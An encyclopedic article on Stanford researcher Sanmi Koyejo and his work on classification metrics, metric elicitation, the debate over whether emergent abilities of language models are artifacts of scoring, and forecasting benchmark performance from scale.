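# Sanmi Koyejo on emergent abilities, predictable scaling and the measurement of trustworthy AI

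## Koyejo's career and early work on choosing metrics

Sanmi (Oluwasanmi) Koyejo is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University. He studies how researchers choose what to measure in machine-learning systems and how that choice affects their conclusions. He is best known for co-writing a 2023 paper arguing that reported sudden jumps in the abilities of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came largely from how researchers scored the models' answers.

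Koyejo grew up in Lagos, Nigeria, and earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, which lists him in the class of 2005. He began graduate work in wireless communications at the University of Texas at Austin, where he took his first machine-learning courses to build better radios. He told The Africa I Know, an online magazine, that he and his first doctoral adviser decided they were not a good match. He seriously considered leaving the programme, but found a new adviser and moved to machine learning permanently. After his PhD, he spent three years as a research associate in psychology at Stanford, started a lab at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, worked for Google in Accra, and returned to Stanford in 2022.

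There he leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), a lab whose stated aim is to ground AI evaluation in measurement theory, the study of when a number can stand for the property it is meant to measure. The doctoral students STAIR listed in August 2026 include Rylan Schaeffer and Brando Miranda, who wrote the 2023 paper with Koyejo, and Sang Truong, who works on cheaper and more reliable testing. Schaeffer was lead author on the 2023 paper and several later ones, and most of the work people associate with Koyejo is joint work of this kind.

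### Benchmarks, metrics and scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule, called a metric, for turning a model's answers into a number. One task can have many metrics. Suppose a benchmark includes the problem 59 × 59, which equals 3481, and a model answers 3482. The score is zero under a metric that counts only fully correct answers, but three quarters under one that counts correct digits.

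Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's scale is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or the amount of data or computation used to train it. A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to its scale. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the error by the same factor, say 0.8, so researchers can measure small models and estimate the error of a larger one before training it. Schmidt Sciences funds a project of Koyejo's to extend such laws with other predictors, including the composition of the training data.

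### The best classifier for a given metric

Koyejo's early papers deal with binary classifiers, which are simpler programs than language models and sort cases into positive and negative. Four counts describe how well a classifier does: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). Together they form the confusion matrix.

Accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right, is a poor metric when positives are rare. If 10 patients in 1,000 have cancer, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore often use F1, which leaves out the true negatives:

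F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The program that finds no cancers has an F1 of zero. But F1 is harder to handle mathematically than accuracy, which is an average over patients, each scored 1 if classified correctly and 0 if not. *Consistency Analysis for Binary Classification Revisited*, a later paper by Dembczyński, Kotłowski, Koyejo and colleagues, notes that F1 and related metrics cannot be written as a simple average over examples. The value of getting one patient right depends on the results for all the others. If a classifier finds 5 of the 10 cancers and raises 5 false alarms, its F1 is 0.50, and finding a sixth cancer raises it by 0.07. With 50 false alarms, the sixth cancer adds only 0.03. Most training methods add up errors case by case, so it was not obvious how to train a classifier for such a metric, or even what the best possible classifier would look like.

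In 2014 Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, identified the best classifier for any metric that is a ratio of two weighted sums of the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The classifier estimates the probability that a case is positive and compares it with a cut-off that depends on the metric.

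For F1, the cut-off is half the best F1 that any classifier can achieve on the problem. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the number of actual positives and the number of cases labelled positive. Labelling one more patient positive adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator with probability *p*, the chance that the patient is ill. The fraction is expected to rise only if 2*p* is larger than its current value. So if the best achievable F1 is 0.6, the classifier should flag everyone whose probability of cancer is above 0.3, including patients who are more likely healthy than ill.

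The general result covers this and the other cases in one formula. Any metric in the family can be rewritten as

L = (c₀ + c₁·TP + c₂·γ) / (d₀ + d₁·TP + d₂·γ)

where TP is now a share of all cases and γ is the share labelled positive. If L* is the best achievable value, the cut-off is (d₂L* − c₂) / (c₁ − d₁L*), provided that the denominator of this expression is positive; if it is negative, the classifier should flag the cases below the cut-off instead. Some familiar metrics come out as follows.

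| Metric | What it measures | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all cases classified correctly | 1/2 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | L*/2 |
| Jaccard similarity | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | L*/(1 + L*) |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are positive | L* |
| Recall | share of positive cases that the classifier flags | 0 |

The last row implies that anyone who cares only about recall should flag everybody. F1 has a milder form of the same weakness. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) independently derived the same half-of-F1 rule and pointed out that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by labelling every case positive. Koyejo and co-authors also credited the F1 case to earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, and contributed the general rule themselves.

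In practice nobody knows L* in advance, so the 2014 paper's first algorithm splits the data. It fits an ordinary probability model on one part, then tries cut-offs on the other and keeps the one with the highest score. Koyejo and colleagues proved that, if the probability estimates become accurate as the data grow, the resulting score approaches the best possible one. Gains in their experiments varied. On a set of images in six scene categories, average F1 rose from 0.40 with the standard cut-off of one half to 0.69, and on handwritten letters from 0.48 to 0.57. On news articles the standard cut-off did about as well as the tuned one, which surprised the researchers. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) still discusses the approach as one of the main existing methods, and proposes alternatives. Koyejo told The Africa I Know that the results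 of this early work were "surprising at the time but may seem obvious in retrospect".

### Asking an expert for the metric

A practitioner can use the thresholding result once the metric is fixed, but it doesn't help them choose the metric. That choice can require deciding how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth. A doctor may make this tradeoff every day and still be unable to put a number on it.

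*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018), written at Illinois with Koyejo as senior author, proposed a way to find the number, called metric elicitation. An expert sees the confusion matrices of two classifiers at a time and says only which classifier is better. The thresholding result makes the search short. Suppose the doctor's metric is *w*·TN + (1 − *w*)·TP, with *w* between 0 and 1. The best classifier for that metric flags every patient whose probability of cancer is at least *w*, so the doctor's trade-off can be found by finding the cut-off whose results she likes best. As the cut-off increases, her approval rises to a single peak and then falls.

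If the doctor thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *w* is 0.1. The program starts with cut-offs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and asks her to compare each with the next, which takes four questions. She prefers 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1, so the peak must lie below 0.5 and the program discards the upper half. It then spaces five new cut-offs between 0 and 0.5 and repeats. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds, or forty answers, narrow it to less than 0.001. Hiranandani and colleagues also proved that no method based on such comparisons can do fundamentally better, because the number of questions has to grow with the logarithm of the precision wanted.

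This assumes that the doctor already has a fixed trade-off, even if she cannot state it, and that it depends only on the four counts in the confusion matrix. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is worse in a patient of 30 than in one of 85 does not meet this assumption, because the matrix counts the two cases together. Neither does one who cares whether she can understand how the classifier reaches its decisions. The theory allows for wrong answers only when two classifiers are nearly tied by her own standard. It does not cover mistakes she makes because she is bored, or changes in her preferences during the questioning.

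The 2018 experiments used simulated experts, which meet these conditions by construction, and recovered simple weighted metrics almost exactly. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, again with Koyejo, ran the first test on people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022). They built a website around a breast-cancer dataset and recruited ten people aged 25 to 28, half of whom reported no knowledge of healthcare. After the search had settled on a metric for each person, participants answered fifteen more random comparisons. The metrics predicted between 73% and 100% of the answers, depending on the person, and more than 85% for nine of the ten.

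Ali and colleagues acknowledged that they had no baseline for comparison. Everyone in the study thought missed cancers were worse than false alarms, so a crude metric that simply penalized missed cancers more might also have predicted many of the answers. The interviews afterwards give better support for the idea. None of the ten participants could say with full confidence how much worse a missed cancer was, and they found comparing easier than naming a figure. The recovered trade-offs also varied widely. One participant weighted true positives less than twice as heavily as true negatives, while two others weighted them about 31 times as heavily. Elicitation can capture each person's trade-off accurately, but it doesn't settle whose metric the hospital should use.

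Whose preferences count matters more when a classifier treats groups of people differently. In *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) extended the method to metrics with three unknown parts: the weight of each type of error, the weight of each gap in error rates between two groups, and a number λ between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between fairness and overall performance. The procedure separates these parts through its choice of questions. The first questions compare classifiers that treat all groups alike, so the fairness term is zero and only the error weights can affect the answers. The next questions use classifiers that assign everyone in some groups to the same class, which makes the direction of every gap known and allows the gap weights to be worked out. A final search finds λ.

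Here too the experts were simulated, and the method assumes that the groups do not overlap and are known beforehand. It also needs more comparisons than any human expert will sit through. By the paper's formula, at the precision the authors used, the simplest case of two classes and two groups takes hundreds of comparisons, and five classes with five groups takes tens of thousands. The authors suggest that a population of users could replace the expert, with two classifiers run side by side and compared by user engagement, but a company that does this has already chosen engagement as its metric.

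Alongside this work, Koyejo wrote papers with Cong Xie and Indranil Gupta on Byzantine-robust learning, in which many machines train a model together even though some may be faulty or hostile (Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, *Research Topics*).

### Black in AI and Virtue AI

Koyejo founded Black in AI around 2016 with a few others who, like him, had each been the only Black person they knew in the field. The organisation supports Black researchers through mentoring, workshops and help with graduate applications. He became its president, and told NJIT that it had grown to about 5,000 people. He has argued publicly that the people who build a system affect whom it works for. "Africans should have a seat at the table," he told The Africa I Know. He gave NJIT three examples: cameras that work less well on some skin tones, police tools that make more mistakes on darker-skinned people, and his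 own group's finding that COVID patients who spoke little English received worse care. These cases are evidence of unequal results, but his view that a more varied team would have prevented them is a judgement from experience, and he offers no test of it in the interviews. He has also briefed members of Congress, and in 2024 he co-wrote a policy brief with nine others for the Congressional Black Caucus on the effects of AI on Black Americans.

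Koyejo also has a commercial interest in evaluation. He founded Virtue AI with the computer scientists Bo Li, Dawn Song and Carlos Guestrin. According to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025), the company sells automated attacks that probe a customer's AI tools for weaknesses, filters that block forbidden outputs, and protection for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf). Research showing that models are less safe than they look, or that existing tests miss important failures, helps to sell such products. The lab also has a financial interest in findings that favor AI developers, since its funders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and its papers include a 2023 assessment of OpenAI's GPT models.

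In June 2026 Meta hired Li, Song, Koyejo and other Virtue AI employees. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) described this as hiring a team rather than buying a company, and reported that Koyejo would work under Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research lab. In July, Koyejo's home page still listed his Stanford professorship. On October 2, Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, and its spokesman attributed this to clashing work styles (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

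## Emergent abilities as an effect of the metric

Scaling laws forecast a language model's average error in predicting text, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance improved abruptly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one arithmetic benchmark, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, then jumped, and Google's LaMDA did so at 68 billion.

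Some jumps surprised the models' developers. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the changes those researchers had proposed.

In the study of complex systems, "emergence" has a broader meaning and describes any system that nobody can explain by looking only at its parts. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University policy centre, notes that confusion over the term has hampered discussion among journalists, researchers and members of Congress. The dispute over Koyejo's paper concerns only the narrower claim about scale.

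In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) divided that claim into two parts. The first is that abilities emerge sharply, going from absent to present almost at once, and the second is that they emerge unpredictably, at model sizes nobody foresaw. They argued that both properties come mainly from the metric. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Koyejo credited the idea to Schaeffer, who had noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how researchers scored it. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

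### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from a model's loss on a single token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative

The probability of getting the token right is then *p* = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Suppose the answer is *L* tokens long and the metric is exact-match accuracy, which gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model scores about *p*^L. Token edit distance instead counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about *L*(1 − *p*), which is linear in *p*.

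For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each step down the table removes one wrong token. Exact-match accuracy rises by 3 percentage points in the first step, 14 in the second and 42 in the third.

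Small test sets make the curve look even sharper. A model with *p* = 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a reader may conclude that it can't do the task. The number of large models available to test also matters. OpenAI offered researchers four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last is 26 times as large as the one before it, so any gradual improvement between them looks like a single jump.

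Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a one may get two digits wrong together. The more errors cluster, the further exact-match accuracy rises above *p*^L. If all five tokens were always right or wrong together, the score would be *p*, and exact match would not make the curve any sharper. Real models are therefore needed to test whether *p*^L is a close enough approximation.

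### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first had the four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match accuracy, performance jumped with model size when the answer was four or five digits long, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. With more test questions, they found that every model, including the smallest, did better than chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^L predicts. This experiment is their best evidence, because the metric changed while the models' answers stayed the same, and the formula worked even though its assumption is false.

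Schaeffer and colleagues ran their second test on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks assembled by hundreds of researchers. Wei had hand-labelled the cases he considered emergent. These cases occurred under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of them. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, and if most of them do, the 92% is less striking.

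They also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gave and the actual outcomes, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared. Multiple-choice grade changes only when the correct option becomes the most probable, whereas the Brier score changes with every shift in probability.

In the third test, the researchers tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed threshold, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when the researchers gave credit only for classifying a whole set correctly.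 This proves that a metric can create a jump, but it doesn't prove that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

The paper adds a warning about chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, anyone who looks through all the combinations should expect to find a few jumps in the noise. (The May 2023 preprint puts the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.)

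The three researchers stress in their discussion that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their argument concerns the cases already reported. Elsewhere in the paper they make the much stronger claim that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues had already raised the weaker version in 2022. They noted that exact match could disguise steady gains on long answers, and found that LaMDA's loss improved on all six tasks they examined even while its scores were close to random. They considered the metric an incomplete explanation, so the two groups disagree largely about how many of the jumps it explains.

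### Tasks that count only when wholly right

In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but denied that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought giving it partial credit would be unhelpful and arbitrary.

Miranda defended partial credit in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). He pointed out that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some of the marks, because teachers don't conclude from one slip that the pupil can't do mathematics. This is a good reason to use partial credit when testing what a model has learned, but a weaker one when testing whether anybody can rely on its answers. Wei's objection that such scoring can be arbitrary also has some merit, since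 token edit distance treats 978 and 376 as equally good attempts at 378 if each digit is a token.

In his essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted the mathematics but drew a different conclusion. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply around the time her jumps reach a metre. Barak argued that many real tasks work this way, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task 8% of the time, and at 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time. Here *p*^L correctly describes the task itself, and the sudden gain in usefulness is real even though accuracy per step improves gradually.

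Wei's post also discussed the shortage of large models. He granted that the curve might well look smooth with enough intermediate sizes, but said that no one could predict the later rise from the flat part. The GPT-3 arithmetic results answer this fairly well, because with enough test questions the flat part was in fact rising. Wei's better example is a set of tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Under the simple model, exact-match accuracy always rises when *p* rises, so the metric cannot make steady improvement look like a decline.

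### Explaining a jump is easier than forecasting one

If the metric causes the jump in a known way, the jump should be predictable. To predict it, a researcher would measure *p* in small models, extend the trend to a larger one and raise the result to the power *L*. Schaeffer and colleagues instead explained the curves of existing models, and they chose the smooth metrics knowing where the jumps were.

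Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement or when, "so in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. His own group had found that loss improved before accuracy did, but they had not been able to use this to forecast accuracy.

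Errors in the forecast multiply over the length of the answer. Suppose the answer has 50 tokens and a researcher predicts that the next model will get each right with probability 0.98, but the true figure is 0.96. The researcher expects an accuracy of 36% and gets 13%. Barak raised the deeper problem that for many tasks nobody knows the steps in advance, so there is no *p* to measure and no *L* to raise it to. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer, Koyejo and others examined why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

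### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Unlike the objections so far, several later studies directly challenge the paper's first premise, that error on the individual tokens of an answer falls smoothly with scale.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 benchmarks with their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting ordinary text. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A model's average loss over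 billions of tokens can thus fall smoothly while its chance of correctly answering a particular kind of question stays the same.

Du and colleagues also disputed the LaMDA result, because a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands the questions better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second appears twice as good, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They calculated that, by this standard, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted. The calculation assumes that the plotted scores had been divided by the number of options,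 which Du and colleagues inferred from how low the scores were.

The objection to the Brier score is sound whether or not the inference about LaMDA is right. But Du and colleagues' result looks more like a bend than a jump, because performance "gradually climbs" beyond the threshold. It is better evidence that abilities are unpredictable than that they emerge sharply. Other developers can't watch for a loss of 2.2 in their own models, because the figure depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

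Performance on some tasks also jumps under metrics that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the field, lists modular arithmetic, the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve, which weakens part of this evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that ROUGE-L-Sum, a common metric that rewards overlap with reference answers, falls sharply when the per-token error rate rises from 5% to 10%. That defence doesn't work for phonetic transliteration, where Wei pointed to a large kink in the loss itself, which the 2023 model assumes to be smooth.

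The clearest counterexamples come from very small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. In one task, the model had to supply a single token to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. Because the answer is only one token long, *p*^L equals *p*, so the metric does not distort the probability.

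Baherwani and colleagues also found that, at the moment of the jump, the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on when predicting the next one. When they copied these attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability. So there was a real and sudden change inside the model, which the mirage argument had made seem unnecessary for explaining such jumps. However, these jumps happened over the course of training, and in simple skills such as copying. They are linked to scale because larger models acquired the skills earlier and more reliably.

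The timing of the jump also varied between runs of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had made this variation central to their explanation of emergence. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, most models either learned to add the longer numbers or failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

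This explains how an individual model can show a real jump in performance while the average over many training runs changes gradually. Developers usually train only one large model at each size because training is expensive. If the first two models fail and the third succeeds, the plot shows a sudden leap, although another set of runs might have shown steady progress. The same effect can produce the declines that Wei pointed to. In one artificial task, average performance fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

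Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match was responsible for the two groups. The groups remained when they scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a continuous measure. They also found two groups when they partly reset a 500-million-parameter model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. Those groups differed mostly in whether the model had learned the modest skill of answering in multiple-choice format. Nobody can afford hundreds of runs of a leading model, so it is unclear how much of the best current systems' performance is due to this kind of luck.

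On this evidence, the metric explains the arithmetic jumps in GPT-3 well, and probably many other jumps on tasks with long answers, but it doesn't explain all of them. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine in 2024, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."

### Sudden dangerous capabilities

Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, and mentioned inadvertent deception and harmful content. If risks can emerge this way, safety tests on one model give little assurance about the next. An open letter had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, citing unpredictable models with "emergent capabilities". The 2023 paper appeared weeks later, and some readers found it reassuring.

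Schaeffer encouraged this reading. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The article itself goes further and tells readers not to worry about developing such a system by accident.

Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that "the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for", and that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with the choice of measurement as with what the models are doing. He made no prediction there about general intelligence. He also discussed the paper on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024), where, according to the show's summary, he cast doubt on the significance of emergence because of nonlinear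 metrics.

The paper doesn't fully support Schaeffer's reassurance, because a smooth metric gives warning only if somebody has thought of the dangerous task, found a way to score partial progress on it, and tested enough models to see a trend. If a cyberattack requires 50 steps in a row, an evaluator who records only completed attacks would see the success rate go from 8% to 61% as reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, and might have little warning before that. An evaluator who scores each step separately over many trials could track the improvement. But if one of the steps depends on a skill that models acquire abruptly, like the copying skill in Baherwani's experiments, scoring the steps separately would not give warning of that skill either.

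## Forecasting what future models will do

Benchmark scores are much harder to forecast than a model's average loss, even on multiple-choice tests, where errors can't multiply over a long answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Koyejo and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to the probability that models assign to the wrong options.

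### The probability of wrong answers

Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model gives the right one twice the probability that a smaller model did, but the wrong one gains even more. Both probabilities are small because most of the total goes to text other than the two options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
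| Right option's share of the two | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but now gets the question wrong. A forecaster who had predicted the 0.04 perfectly would still have failed to predict the wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect on twelve benchmarks, using five model families with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated how closely several measures of performance tracked the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier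 score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the relationship further. The measures ranked in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks and model families.

The 2024 paper states that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are "insufficient for recovering predictability". This qualifies the 2023 paper, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score. A Brier curve may look smooth across existing models and still be hard to extend to the next one, because the score depends on the probability a model gives to every wrong answer as well as the right one.

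But a correlation on single questions is not a forecast of a benchmark score, which averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out in the average, because probability that moves from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. That is a good reason to doubt that averaging solves the problem, but they did not measure how much error remains. They also cite another group's finding that combining dozens of benchmarks makes trends clearer.

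As a remedy, they suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left the forecasting to future work.

### Many attempts at the same problem

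Developers can also get better results from an existing model by letting it try each problem many times. Earlier researchers had found that, on mathematics and coding problems, the share still unsolved falls roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, again including Koyejo, pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that this is odd, because the chance of failing any single problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts.

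If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.1, that is 0.35 after 10 attempts and about 0.00003 after 100. Now take a large set of problems whose values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is 1/11 after 10 attempts and 1/101 after 100. Ten times as many attempts reduce failures only about tenfold, and the next tenfold increase does the same again. By the hundredth attempt the model has solved nearly all the problems with *p* = 0.1, and most of those left have a *p* of around 1/100 or less. Failure on each of these is still falling exponentially, but very slowly.

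The same reasoning works for other distributions. Suppose that near *p* = 0 the density of problems is C·*p*^(b−1), so that a smaller *b* means more very hard problems. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*kp*), and for large *k* only small values of *p* matter. The average failure rate is then about

∫₀^∞ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once *b* is fixed. The even spread is the case *b* = 1. With *b* = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut failures only by a factor of about three. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies a distribution of this shape. If every problem has a *p* of at least 0.05, say, average failure falls exponentially after all.

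The pattern held for a family of small models tested on 128 mathematics problems. A similar pattern appears in repeated attempts to defeat AI models' safeguards.

The exponent of the power law therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark's designers included, as well as on the model. This explanation also suggests a better way to forecast. Instead of extending the failure curve, a researcher can estimate the distribution of *p* and use it to calculate the failure rate for any *k*. But after 1,000 attempts, a problem with *p* = 1/10,000 usually looks the same as an impossible one. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore use the number of problems the model never solved to fit the lower end of the distribution. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method's error was about a tenth of the standard method's. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agree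 when plenty of attempts are available.

The method must assume a shape for the part of the distribution that nobody can observe, and forecasts for very large numbers of attempts depend heavily on that assumption. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the failure rate will stop falling once it reaches the share of problems that are unsolvable. The measure counts a problem as solved when any attempt is right, which is useful only if somebody can identify the right attempt.

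### Item response theory

Educational testers have long had a way of separating the difficulty of questions from the ability of the people answering them. Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *z*, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination *d* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. When ability θ is one unit above difficulty *z*, the chance is 73% if *d* is 1 and 95% if *d* is 3.

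Testers first calibrate the questions by estimating *z* and *d* from the answers of many test-takers. They can then give a new test-taker an adaptive test, in which a program poses a question, updates its estimate of θ and picks the most informative next question, usually one the test-taker has about an even chance of getting right. A question with the same *d* that the test-taker would get right 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much information.

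Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, written with Schaeffer and Koyejo, used this theory to forecast benchmark scores. The usual approach fits one curve from computation to loss and another from loss to score, and starts again for every benchmark. Truong and colleagues found instead that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

θ ≈ a·log(computation) + b

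This offers another explanation of apparent jumps. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds 1 to θ, and a question has *d* = 3. As θ rises from two units below the question's difficulty to one unit above it, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.2% to 5%, then 50%, then 95%. Ability rises by the same amount each time, and anyone who knew *z* and *d* could have forecast the jump.

The researchers tested the method on 6,612 saved checkpoints of models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of data. They used five mixtures for calibration. For the other twenty, they tried to predict from smaller models which of two mixtures would produce the better billion-parameter model, using 50 adaptively chosen questions from each of ten benchmarks. (That is 500 questions out of 37,682, a saving of nearly 99%. The abstract gives 99.9%, which would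 be right for 50 questions in total.)

The version that used the models' probabilities, rather than only right and wrong answers, matched the best conventional method on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It failed to find a useful trend on the other three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too alike in difficulty and discrimination, which leaves an adaptive test with little variety to choose from.

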